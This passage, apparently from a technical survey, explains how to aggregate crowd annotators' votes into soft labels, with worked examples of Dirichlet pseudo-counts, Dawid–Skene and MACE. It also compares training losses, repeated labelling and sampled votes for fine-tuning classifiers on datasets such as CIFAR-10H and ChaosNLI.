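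These figures assume a new random sample of annotators for each item. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, MultiPICo drew on a pool of 506 people, while the same four people rated all 500 pairs in the paraphrase dataset. If those four are stricter than most, the vote shares for every item shift in the same direction, and adding items will not remove the bias. A model can then match the votes closely but still predict the wider population's judgments poorly.

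### Adding imaginary votes

When five people vote on a comment with P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), there is a 33 per cent chance that none of them says "severe". The soft label then puts the share of "severe" at zero, when it is really a fifth. Bayesian statistics offers a remedy, which is to start from a prior belief about P and update it with the votes. (Bayesian averaging over models is a separate method.)

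The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over label distributions. If it gives each of K labels the same parameter α, and label k receives c(k) of the n votes, the average of the updated belief is

(c(k) + α) / (n + Kα)

The prior works like α imaginary votes, or pseudo-counts, for each label. If all three annotators say yes to a yes-or-no item, the raw share of yes votes is 1, but the estimate is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 with α = 1 and 0.875 with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the central 95 per cent of the updated belief runs from 0.40 to 0.99, so three unanimous votes do not rule out that most people would say no.

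For the comment with P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), adding one pseudo-count per label cuts the expected squared error with five votes from 0.112 to 0.059. This biases the estimate towards an even split, but the estimate varies much less from one sample of annotators to the next. If everyone would call an item "mild", however, the same pseudo-counts change a perfect estimate to (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), with an error of 0.094. With ten labels, five unanimous votes would give a top share of only 0.4. The pseudo-count should therefore suit the dataset, and it should be far below one for photographs on which people mostly agree. An analyst can choose the pseudo-count α that makes the observed vote patterns most probable.

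### Dawid–Skene

Pseudo-counts treat all annotators alike. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, also takes account of who cast each vote. Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*, describe it as a way to explain away the inconsistencies of individual annotators. It assumes that each item i has a true label z that nobody observes, and that each annotator a has a confusion matrix E, whose entry E_a[k, c] is the probability that she answers k when the true label is c. The fitting procedure, called expectation–maximisation, alternates between guessing the true labels and judging the annotators:

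1. Use the vote shares as a first guess at the probability of each true label.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, estimate how common each true label is, π(c), and fill in each annotator's confusion matrix. If an annotator voted "moderate" on a tenth of the items that seem to be truly "mild", that entry is 0.1.
3. For each item, recompute the probability of every possible true label from the votes y_a that it received: p(z = c | votes) ∝ π(c) × Π_a E_a[y_a, c].
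4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The probabilities from the last round of step 3 are called the posterior, and they can serve as a soft label. Suppose one annotator, who is right 95 per cent of the time, says yes to an item, and two others, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, say no. If yes and no are equally common, the yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the two no votes divide them by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. The odds of yes are then about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.89, although only one of the three annotators said yes.

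### MACE

Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE) rests on a simpler account of bad votes. On each item, annotator a either reports the true label, with probability θ, or ignores the item and picks a label from a personal habit ε. The chance that she answers k when the true label is c is

θ_a × [1 if k = c, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_a) × ε_a(k)

Suppose an annotator pays attention half the time and otherwise clicks "mild" in nine cases out of ten, dividing the rest equally between "moderate" and "severe". She answers "mild" with probability 0.95 if the true label is "mild" and 0.45 if it is "severe", so that answer is only about twice as likely in the first case. Her "severe" is 21 times as likely when the true label is "severe" as when it is "mild", because she rarely clicks "severe" when she isn't paying attention. MACE estimates θ and ε for every annotator together with the true labels.

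With ten labels, MACE has ten free parameters per annotator, while Dawid–Skene's confusion matrix has 90. Neither model can learn much about an annotator who labelled only a few items, or few that others also labelled.

### Belief about one answer

Both models assume that each item has exactly one true label. Their posterior gives the probability that each label is the true one given the votes, not the share of people who would choose that label. The two can differ greatly even when every annotator is equally reliable. The table below assumes yes-or-no items, with yes and no equally common, and annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time.

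| Votes (yes–no) | Vote share for yes | With one pseudo-count per label | Dawid–Skene posterior for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 60–40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | above 0.999 |

As votes accumulate, the pseudo-count estimate approaches the real split of opinion, while the posterior approaches certainty. A model trained on the posterior would be overconfident in the same way as one trained on majority labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, a 2026 analysis of language models as judges, similarly distinguishes its goal of matching an empirical distribution of human answers from recovering a hidden true label under a model of annotator error.

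The assumption also affects how the models treat a minority. In HS-Brexit, Dawid–Skene can account for the split between the Muslim annotators and the others only by inferring that some annotators tend to report too much hate or that others tend to miss it. It cannot represent two groups who are both giving their honest view.

The assumption does help, though, when there really is one answer. Wright and Augenstein compared several estimates with reference labels on four tasks. Experts supplied the reference labels for three of the tasks, and for toxicity the reference was the majority vote of a larger pool of annotators. The table gives the average log loss of the estimates before any classifier is trained (lower is better).

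| Estimate | Textual inference | Parts of speech | Toxicity | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 0.355 | 1.004 | 0.462 | 0.072 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.323 | 1.325 | 0.900 | 0.059 |
| MACE | 0.291 | 1.261 | 0.988 | 0.060 |

Both models beat the vote shares on inference and photographs. On toxicity, the most subjective of the four tasks, their loss was about twice that of the vote shares. The vote shares also did better on parts of speech, which subjectivity does not explain, since grammar has fairly firm answers. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports an average annotator accuracy of only 68 per cent on that task, and these models more or less need most votes to be right to find the truth.

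### Separating error from variation

The choice between a vote share and a posterior depends on how many dissenting votes are mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied this by asking annotators to check their own work. Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four saw all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

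Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. One pair consisted of a statement that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents and a claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had answered that the claim follows from the statement, but in the second round all four annotators, including that one, rejected the reason given. Another had answered that the claim contradicts the statement. She also rejected her own reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it.

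By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items were errors, or 15 per cent. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors therefore accounted for part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. This count probably overstates slips of attention, because the annotators read their colleagues' reasons before judging and some may have changed their minds.

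Deleting rare labels would have removed more legitimate variation than error in the data studied by Weber-Genzel and colleagues. They ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators had chosen them, and only 35 of the bottom hundred were errors. Ranking by how few of the annotator's colleagues accepted the reasons given for a label did better, with 47 errors in the bottom hundred.

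*From Ground Truth to Measurement* applies two statistical models to the same annotations. The first treats the consensus label as the truth and counts every departure from it as an error. Under this model, ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error. The second counts only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, and under it ambiguous items had somewhat lower odds of an error (an odds ratio of 0.68). The ninefold figure is partly circular, since the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations. The reversal still suggests that a model that assumes one true label will count as errors some votes that annotators would stand by.

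The same work proposes a test for choosing between the two views, using records of which annotators accept whose reasons. If acceptance varies mainly by item, some items are hard and a shared truth is plausible. If certain pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's reasons, they probably read the items in a way that others don't, and a single truth fits poorly. The test needs a second round of judgments, which in VariErr NLI took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the labelling.

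### Classifiers trained on estimated labels

Wright and Augenstein then trained classifiers on the different estimates and tested them under distribution shift, using data from a different source or labels from a different group of annotators. They compared seven kinds of soft label, including vote shares, Dawid–Skene and MACE, along with the average of all seven.

No single estimate was best on every task and metric. Dawid–Skene had the highest macro F1 on parts of speech (71.2, against 69.8 for majority labels) and on toxicity (71.1 against 68.3), while MACE scored only 64.0 on toxicity. After temperature scaling, the average of the seven estimates was the only soft label that had lower log loss than majority labels on all four tasks. The difference was clear on toxicity (0.440 against 0.459) but negligible on textual inference (0.595 against 0.596), which had only 800 training examples.

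Most of these scores measure agreement with the reference label. For toxicity, Wright and Augenstein also measured total variation distance from the test annotators' vote shares, which directly tests how well a classifier matches the human distribution. Training on plain vote shares or on the average gave low distances. Training on Dawid–Skene or MACE labels matched more comments almost exactly but produced larger errors on others, and did worse overall. The best choice of label depends on the score, however, because plain vote shares had the worst log loss on the same task (0.613), with large differences between training runs.

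*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) supplements votes with annotators' stated confidence and, on one dataset, an optional second-choice label. An annotator who is 70 per cent sure of her first choice contributes 0.7 to that label and 0.3 to her second choice. A Bayesian step then adjusts each annotator's confidence according to how often the others agree with her, and the soft label is the average over annotators.

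| Training label | Macro F1, vaccine stance (4 labels) | Macro F1, COVID-19 disinformation (10 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Soft label with confidence | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| The same with the Bayesian step | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| Dawid–Skene, without confidence | 71.7 | 19.6 |

The Bayesian step improved results by 0.7 points on the first dataset and worsened them by 0.7 on the second. Wu and colleagues attribute the second result to a small dataset with ten labels, in which annotators shared too few items to show who was reliable. The formula may also have contributed, because it combines the stated confidence with a uniform prior over labels before accounting for agreement. This turns a confidence of 0.7 into 0.44 with four labels and 0.21 with ten. The team also reports high variance between test folds, so differences this small are weak evidence.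 Dawid–Skene's drop to 19.6 is much larger, and is consistent with its need to estimate 90 numbers per annotator. These results don't measure fidelity, because Wu and colleagues assume one true label and deliberately tested on items with high agreement.

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) keeps the uncertainty about the label shares in the target itself. It turns each vote into an opinion that divides a total of 1 between belief in the labels and uncertainty, then converts that opinion to a Dirichlet distribution. On a yes-or-no item, an annotator who says yes with an uncertainty of 0.5 counts as two votes for yes, added to a prior of one pseudo-count per label. A second, identical opinion brings the votes for yes to four. If a project trusts an annotator half as much, her opinion counts as two thirds of a vote instead of two votes.

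On simulated votes from annotators of varying reliability, this method recovered the true distributions much better than vote shares did, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.130 against 0.312. The simulation supplied information about reliability that real projects seldom have. On one of four real datasets, which contained medical sentences, the classifier trained on these encodings matched the votes more closely than one trained on vote shares with cross-entropy (0.120 against 0.127). It matched them less closely on the other three. Vasilakes and colleagues note that none of the four datasets records everything the method can use.

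Bayesian labels can also be used to check an evaluation. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from the language model GPT-5.2. When scored against majority labels, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels had the higher macro F1 on three of four pretrained networks. To see whether majority voting had produced this result, they rescored all the classifiers against pseudo-count estimates, (k + 1)/(N + 2) for k hostile votes out of N, and against Dawid–Skene posteriors.

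The comparison came out the same way on all four networks. It was less stable for labels from a second language model, Qwen3.5. On two networks, the human-trained classifier scored higher than the Qwen-trained one against majority labels but lower against both Bayesian estimates. On one network, the GPT-trained classifier scored 0.771 against majority labels, 0.771 against Dawid–Skene and 0.632 against pseudo-counts, which is consistent with Dawid–Skene posteriors close to 0 or 1 for most comments. All these scores use only the label that a classifier picks, so they do not measure whether its probabilities match the split.

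### More items or more votes per item

A project that can pay for B votes has to decide how many to spend on each item. To compare two models by Brier score, one vote per item is the most efficient choice. Let s² be the variance of the score difference from item to item when the vote shares are exact, and v the extra variance from relying on a single vote. With n votes on each of B/n items, the variance of the average difference is

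(n s² + v) / B

Extra votes on the same item reduce only the noise from voting, while new items also reduce the noise from sampling items. The formula's value is smallest at n = 1, or one vote per item, provided new items cost nothing to collect.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports experiments on ranking systems by human ratings, in which studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. For training, *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) reports that a model can reach its best performance with fewer votes per item than the dataset offers.

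However, single votes cannot show which items divide people, and an evaluator cannot estimate the noise floor from them. Estimating the split on a particular item requires enough votes on that item to reduce the expected error, (1 − Σ P(k)²)/n, where n is the number of votes. Contested items need more votes. For a given total number of votes, the total error is lowest when each item's share is proportional to the square root of its 1 − Σ P(k)². For example, suppose one comment has P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and another has P = (0.95, 0.05, 0). Dividing ten votes equally leaves a combined expected error of 0.131, while giving seven to the first and three to the second leaves 0.112.

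It is hard to know in advance which items are contested. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion, and finds that models can predict the variance of ratings moderately well from the item alone. But the models often underestimated disagreement on items where people took opposite sides, so allocating votes by their predictions would give too few to some of the most divisive items. Collecting a few votes first and adding more where they differ, as the GoEmotions team did, avoids relying on a model.

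Hakimi and colleagues bought one vote for each of 3,800 training comments and three to six for each of 1,200 test comments. The study cost $416, or about five cents a vote. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, but it answered only once per comment, so its labels don't show how people would split. Classifiers trained on those labels were also more confident when wrong, making 11 to 30 per cent of their errors at a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for classifiers trained on human votes.

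## Fine-tuning on soft labels: losses and ways of presenting the votes

The simplest form of soft-label training changes only the target. Developers can also show the network one vote at a time, or replace cross-entropy with a different loss. Most of the experiments below use fine-tuning, which means further training a network that has already learned from other data.

### One training step

For the comment with vote shares P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), raw scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 give Q = (0.736, 0.164, 0.100). The rule that the gradient is the prediction minus the target follows from writing the cross-entropy in terms of the scores:

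L = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k P(k) z_k

When z_k rises slightly, the first term grows at the rate Q(k) and the second at the rate P(k), so

∂L/∂z_k = Q(k) − P(k)

The training program multiplies this gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the scores. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 1.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the step | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
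| Gradient under the soft label | 0.136 | −0.036 | −0.100 |
| Gradient under the majority label | −0.264 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| Prediction after a soft-label step | 0.696 | 0.184 | 0.119 |
| Prediction after a majority-label step | 0.807 | 0.117 | 0.076 |

The two targets also push the scores for "moderate" and "severe" in opposite directions. The soft label stops pushing once the score for "mild" is 1.10 above each of the others, because softmax then gives the label's own probabilities, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), whereas the majority label keeps widening the gap.

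In a real network, one item's scores can't change independently, because they depend on weights that all items share. The program therefore passes the gradient back to the weights and averages it over a batch of items. This sharing helps when votes are few. If S is the soft label from a random sample of annotators, the average of Q − S over possible samples is Q − P. S may be far from P for any one item, but the errors tend to cancel across similar items, provided the network doesn't memorise individual items.

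### One vote at a time

Repeated labelling turns the comment into five training examples with the same text, three labelled "mild", one "moderate" and one "severe". Each copy has a one-label target, and its gradient is Q minus that target. For the score of "mild", the gradient is −0.264 on three copies and 0.736 on two, so the average is 0.136, the same as under the soft label. The averages for the other scores also match those under the soft label, as long as the weights stay fixed until all five gradients are averaged.

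If items have different numbers of votes, repeated labelling also gives more weight to items with more votes. In GoEmotions, a comment with five raters would count five thirds as much as one with three. Dividing each copy's loss by the item's number of votes gives every item equal weight.

A second method keeps one copy of each item and draws a new label for it at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data). Labels are drawn in proportion to their vote shares, so "mild" comes up in three epochs out of five on average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the expected loss equals the soft-label cross-entropy and that the expected gradient is Q − P. This works because cross-entropy, unlike Manhattan distance, is linear in the target.

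The individual gradients are much noisier, however. If e_y is the target that puts all its weight on the drawn label y, the expected squared length of the gradient is

E‖Q − e_y‖² = ‖Q − P‖² + 1 − Σ P(k)²

For the comment, ‖Q − P‖² is 0.03 and the noise term 1 − Σ P(k)² is 0.56, nearly 19 times as large. The noise term is zero for a unanimous item and grows with disagreement. Dividing it by the number of votes gives the sampling-noise floor of the Brier score. Much of the noise averages out over a batch and over successive epochs, but it doesn't vanish when Q reaches P, so the learning rate has to fall towards the end of training for the weights to settle.

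Peterson and colleagues tried per-epoch sampling when they introduced CIFAR-10H, hoping the extra variation would reduce overfitting. On held-out images, sampling matched the annotators about as well as soft labels did. The PyramidNet network had a cross-entropy of 0.28 with either method, and the VGG network had 0.35 with sampling and 0.34 with soft labels. On a separate set of photographs with one correct label each, sampling lowered the loss from 0.49 to 0.42 for one network but made no difference for several others.

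### Sampled votes on CIFAR-10H

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods more systematically. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the rest. Besides random draws, they tried a method they call multipass, which shuffles an image's votes once and then uses them in turn, one per epoch. With about 51 votes per image and 200 epochs, training uses each vote about four times.

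Sampling and soft labels performed almost identically when all the votes were available. Over ten seeds (runs with different random starting points and data splits), the average cross-entropy against the vote shares was 0.505 for sampling and 0.510 for soft labels. Accuracy was 87.0 and 86.9 per cent respectively, and entropy correlation was 0.395 and 0.391. Multipass performed about as well in a comparison with five seeds.

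They then simulated sparser data by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the observed shares. Here the sampled votes did better at every size. The table gives the average cross-entropy over five seeds (lower is better).

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Random draw each epoch | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
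| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Repeating multipass with the votes in a different order gave similar results. That brings the number of comparisons with soft labels to twelve, all in the same direction, and in nine of them all five seeds agreed. None of the twelve could have reached statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, because the smallest possible p-value with five pairs of runs is 1/32, or 0.031, and the correction requires at least one below about 0.004.

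Since the expected objective is the same, any real advantage of sampling must come from how training proceeds. One plausible explanation is that a network can memorise a soft label made from five votes, a fixed and often inaccurate target, in 200 epochs, but has more difficulty memorising a label that changes every epoch. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that sampling lost its benefit when they kept each drawn label for longer. Cross-entropy rose from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.546 with one every five epochs and 0.669 with one every fifty. The last figure partly reflects lost information, because the network is then trained on only four draws per image.

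They also found that the improvement over soft labels was larger on images whose sparse vote shares were further from the full distribution, although the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). If sampling helps because sparse targets are inaccurate, it should help most with five votes, but the average gain was 0.02 to 0.03 with five votes and 0.03 to 0.04 with fifty. It nearly disappeared with the full data, which has about 51 votes per image. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25. Variation between runs is the most likely reason for these irregularities, and five seeds are too few to rule it out.

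Sampling led to flatter minima than soft labels did, meaning that small changes to the trained weights raised the loss less. The largest curvature of the loss was about 105 for random draws and 242 for soft labels. Multipass, which fixes the vote order in advance, gave 104, so the effect seems to come from using one vote at a time rather than from randomness. Flatness alone is weak evidence of quality, since the flattest network came from a control experiment in which training failed.

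In that control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions among the images before sampling. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent, close to chance for ten labels, and cross-entropy rose to 2.30, the value for a network that gives every label a probability of one tenth. Softening the targets is therefore not enough to produce the good results. The control is harsh, though, because it also breaks the link between an image and its correct label, so a picture of a cat may get votes for "truck".

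An experiment by Peterson and colleagues better isolates the effect of the votes on individual images. They gave every image in a category that category's average vote distribution, so a cat photograph's label was still mostly "cat" but no longer reflected anything particular to that photograph. With these labels, cross-entropy against human votes was 0.36 for PyramidNet and 0.42 for VGG, compared with 0.28 and 0.34 when each image had its own soft label.

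All the results on sparse votes come from one dataset and one network. The simulation also draws votes independently for each image, so it leaves out the shared bias that arises when the same few people label many items.

### Adding a majority-label task

Some researchers want to keep the majority label, or an expert's label, as the main target and use the votes as extra information. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) does this with multi-task learning. The network has two sets of outputs on top of shared layers, one for the single reference label and one for the soft label, and training minimises the sum of their losses.

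Separate outputs allow each to fit its own target, while the shared layers learn from both. A single output trained on both targets would have the gradient 2Q − P − (1, 0, 0), and its prediction for the comment would settle halfway between the targets, at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A developer who wants probabilities that match the votes should read them from the soft-label output, since the other is still trained towards certainty.

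Fornaciari and colleagues tested the method on part-of-speech tagging and on deciding whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. They tried three losses for the soft-label output: cross-entropy, KL(P||Q) and the inverse, KL(Q||P). The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Training | Parts of speech, cross-validation | Parts of speech, separate test set | Stemming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label only | 85.73 | 85.84 | 73.59 |
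| With soft labels, KL(P‖Q) | 86.62 | 85.93 | 75.63 |
| With soft labels, KL(Q‖P) | 86.55 | 86.29 | 77.09 |
| With soft labels, cross-entropy | 86.76 | 86.27 | 75.26 |

The reference labels did not come from a majority of the same votes, so the soft labels added information. To check whether this explained the gains, the team retrained the main output on majority labels instead. Accuracy was lower overall, but the two-task networks were still more accurate on all three tests. On stemming, the F1 score fell with every loss function (from 58.85 to between 57.06 and 57.85), even though accuracy rose.

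Cross-entropy and KL(P||Q) have identical gradients, since they differ only by the entropy of the votes. Any gap between their scores is therefore due to chance or implementation details. The gap is as large as 0.4 points in the table and 1.2 points on stemming in the majority-label experiment. Fornaciari and colleagues found no significant differences between the losses, though they note that inverse KL was usually best. On stemming, it leads by at least 1.5 points, which is more than the gap between the two equivalent losses.

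These results concern only the reference label. Fornaciari and colleagues did not measure the distance between predictions and votes because they saw no generally accepted way to do so. They made their soft labels by passing the annotations through softmax, so that no label would have a probability of zero. Softmax turns the counts 3, 1 and 1 into (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) and the shares 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 into (0.43, 0.29, 0.29), so a network that fitted either target perfectly would not reproduce the vote shares.

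### Losses that neglect unlikely labels

The inverse divergence, KL(Q||P), is zero when the model's prediction Q equals the label distribution P, so minimizing it should not make a network that can match P collapse onto one label. Singh and colleagues mistakenly write that for P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is smallest when the model predicts (1, 0, 0), where it is actually 0.51. Its reputation for collapsing comes from models too simple to match P, which inevitably miss part of it.

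Losses with the same minimum can differ in how strongly they correct a bad prediction. Suppose the votes are again (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but the network predicts (0.8, 0.199, 0.001), giving "severe" almost no probability. The next table shows each loss's gradient on the score for "severe". A more negative gradient pushes the score up more strongly.

| Loss | Gradient on "severe" |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, or KL(P‖Q) | −0.199 |
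| Inverse KL, KL(Q‖P) | −0.006 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) | −0.003 |
| 1 − soft accuracy | −0.001 |

The last three gradients are small because each contains the factor Q(severe). With these losses, a network that wrongly gives a label a probability near zero gets almost no signal to raise it, however many annotators chose that label. The cross-entropy gradient stays proportional to how far the predicted probability falls below the vote share. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and soft accuracy limit the penalty for underpredicting a label, which makes them robust as scores but weak as training signals early on, when a network may be confidently wrong.

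Kurniawan and colleagues tried training on the Jensen–Shannon divergence and on their soft F1 scores, hoping that a network trained on the test metric would do best on it. The soft micro F1 loss sometimes failed. On HS-Brexit, one network predicted a probability of zero for every test item. They attribute this to class imbalance, since few of the tweets are hateful. On tasks where each annotator picks one label, this loss equals the total variation distance, which rewards predicting the median vote share instead of the mean. If more than half of the tweets have no votes for hate, zero is the best single prediction for all of them. The macro version, which weights labels equally, did not have this problem.

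Work on ordered labels suggests the same conclusion. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports fine-tuning RoBERTa on two losses that compare cumulative shares, one of which equals the Wasserstein distance. The team concluded that using either loss directly would not be enough.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned language models to predict how different groups of Americans answer opinion polls. They compared Wasserstein distance, which was also their test metric, with KL divergence as the loss. On held-out questions, both losses led to a similar Wasserstein distance, but training on Wasserstein distance led to a higher KL divergence. They chose KL divergence, which also works for answers that have no natural order.

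### Losses that ignore the vote counts

Kurniawan and colleagues also proposed two losses that update the network on only one vote per item at each step. One uses the vote with the smallest loss, and the other uses the vote with the largest.

For the comment, with Q = (0.736, 0.164, 0.100), the losses are 0.31 for a "mild" vote, 1.81 for "moderate" and 2.31 for "severe". The minimum version trains on "mild", which makes "mild" more probable, so the next step picks it again. This reinforces whichever of the annotators' labels the network already rates most probable, even if only one person chose it. The maximum version trains on "severe" until another label becomes the least probable, so the predictions move towards an even split between all the labels that received any votes, which is one third each for this comment.

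Neither loss depends on how many people chose a label, as long as somebody did, so neither can recover the vote shares. An older method, ambiguous labelling, has the same limitation. It makes one training example for each different label an item received, so its target for the comment is also one third for each label.

### Fourteen methods compared

Kurniawan and colleagues compared these methods with majority-label training on six datasets. Four were HS-Brexit, MD-Agreement, ArMIS and ChaosNLI. The other two, their own legal dataset and MFRC, let annotators choose several labels. MFRC has eight labels for moral sentiment. The comparison also included two methods that weight majority labels by how often the annotators agree with the majority, and two that model each annotator separately.

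They fine-tuned small networks with about 100 million parameters on every dataset, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on the English ones. They ran training three times for each method. There were 78 settings, each a combination of dataset, network and metric, with the two parts of ChaosNLI counted separately.

Repeated labelling and soft labels came out best overall. Each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of the 78 settings. The exceptions that Kurniawan and colleagues list fall mostly on metrics that ignore how the probability is spread:

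| Settings in which the method beat majority labels | Accuracy and ordinary F1 | Metrics that use the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labelling | 19 of 26 | 49 of 52 |
| Soft labels | 18 of 26 | 50 of 52 |

This is roughly what one would expect, because training on majority labels directly targets what accuracy measures. Most of the cases where soft labels did worse on accuracy and F1 were with LLaMA. The 78 settings aren't independent evidence, because six metrics score the same predictions, but the advantage of soft labels on metrics that use the probabilities is consistent across very different tasks.

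Repeated labelling and soft labels also matched or beat a network trained directly on the test metric in 23 of the 26 settings that Kurniawan and colleagues checked, and the three exceptions were all on MFRC. The weak correction of neglected labels may be part of the reason, though the study did not test this.

The Jensen–Shannon loss ranked third overall. Multi-task training on soft and majority labels ranked seventh of the 13 alternatives to majority voting, even though the team scored its soft-label output. A second task may help accuracy, as Fornaciari and colleagues found, but here it did not improve on soft labels alone. The three methods that ignore the vote counts ranked last, with the maximum loss followed by ambiguous labelling and the minimum loss. On ArMIS and both parts of ChaosNLI, the minimum loss was consistently worse than majority labels.

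### Does repeated labelling suit larger models?

The two best methods, repeated labelling and soft labels, usually performed alike, but with LLaMA, repeated labelling did better on HS-Brexit and ChaosNLI. Kurniawan and colleagues hypothesise that large models benefit from the flexibility of repeated labelling. They argue that training on soft labels requires a network to predict the whole distribution at once, while training on one vote at a time leaves open how the network spreads its probability during training.

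Repeated labelling and training on soft labels have equal objectives on HS-Brexit and ChaosNLI. Every HS-Brexit tweet has six votes and every ChaosNLI item has a hundred, so repeating items once per vote doesn't change their relative weight. For any given model parameters, the two methods have the same expected gradient, and the best prediction under both is the vote shares. Repeated labelling therefore gives the model no extra freedom in the solution it should reach. Any extra flexibility must come from a different path through training, with noisier updates or more of them.

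The extra updates alone don't seem to explain the results of repeated labelling. Repeated labelling makes the ChaosNLI training set a hundred times larger, so each epoch takes a hundred times as many steps. But Kurniawan and colleagues found that training on soft labels for the same number of steps did not improve the results. Noise remains a possible explanation, because a large model can memorise soft labels more easily than a small one, and the experiments on CIFAR-10H suggest that changing labels may hinder memorisation.

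A more ordinary explanation is the choice of training settings. Kurniawan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for the small networks but used default values for LLaMA to save computation. Noisy single votes and smooth soft labels may need different learning rates, and the default may have suited one of them better. Singh and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for soft and majority labels, and the learning rates they chose differed by a factor of ten on all three of their datasets. The best learning rate can therefore depend a good deal on the form of the target, although they did not test repeated labelling.

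Suh and colleagues tested this directly on Llama-2-7B, a model of similar size, after tuning the learning rate and batch size. They trained it on the most popular answer to each question, on copies of each question with answers repeated in proportion to their shares, or on the answer shares themselves. The table gives the Wasserstein distance to the real answers (lower is better).

| Training target | OpinionQA | SubPOP-Eval |
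|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of each question | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies of each question | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Answer shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

The copies had no advantage here, and the two methods look equivalent apart from rounding. Suh and colleagues estimate the error from rounding the shares to whole copies at about 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100. All four gaps in the table are smaller than those figures, and they shrink as the number of copies grows. Suh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on the shares is better, and say that the gap is larger than the rounding error.

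The lawyers in Kurniawan and colleagues' study of metrics did not favour repeated labelling on the large model, LLaMA, either. When they compared its predictions for legal problems, soft labels scored highest (0.130) and repeated labelling came eighth (0.070), behind majority labels (0.092). That study is a limited test of fidelity, but the evidence for a special link between model size and repeated labelling comes from only two datasets and an untuned model.

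Per-epoch sampling keeps the noise of single votes without enlarging the dataset. Comparing it with soft labels on LLaMA, with the learning rate tuned for each method, would take relatively little compute and could show whether the noise helps. Until then, plain soft labels are the more efficient choice for a large model. With only a few votes per item, cycling through the votes takes no more compute than soft labels and may work slightly better.

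## What soft-label training gains over majority-label training

Soft labels can raise a classifier's accuracy, its fidelity, or both. For the cyberbullying comment, a model that predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) instead of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) matches the distribution of annotators' labels better, but its top label is still "mild".

### The 2019 experiments on photographs

Peterson and colleagues collected about fifty votes per image for CIFAR-10H because they expected training on human uncertainty to help classifiers with unfamiliar pictures. They trained eight image networks from scratch on these soft labels, using 9,000 images at a time, and trained the same networks on CIFAR-10's original labels for comparison. The test sets ranged in difficulty from 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photographs to ImageNet-Far, which contained unusual members of each category, such as zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer".

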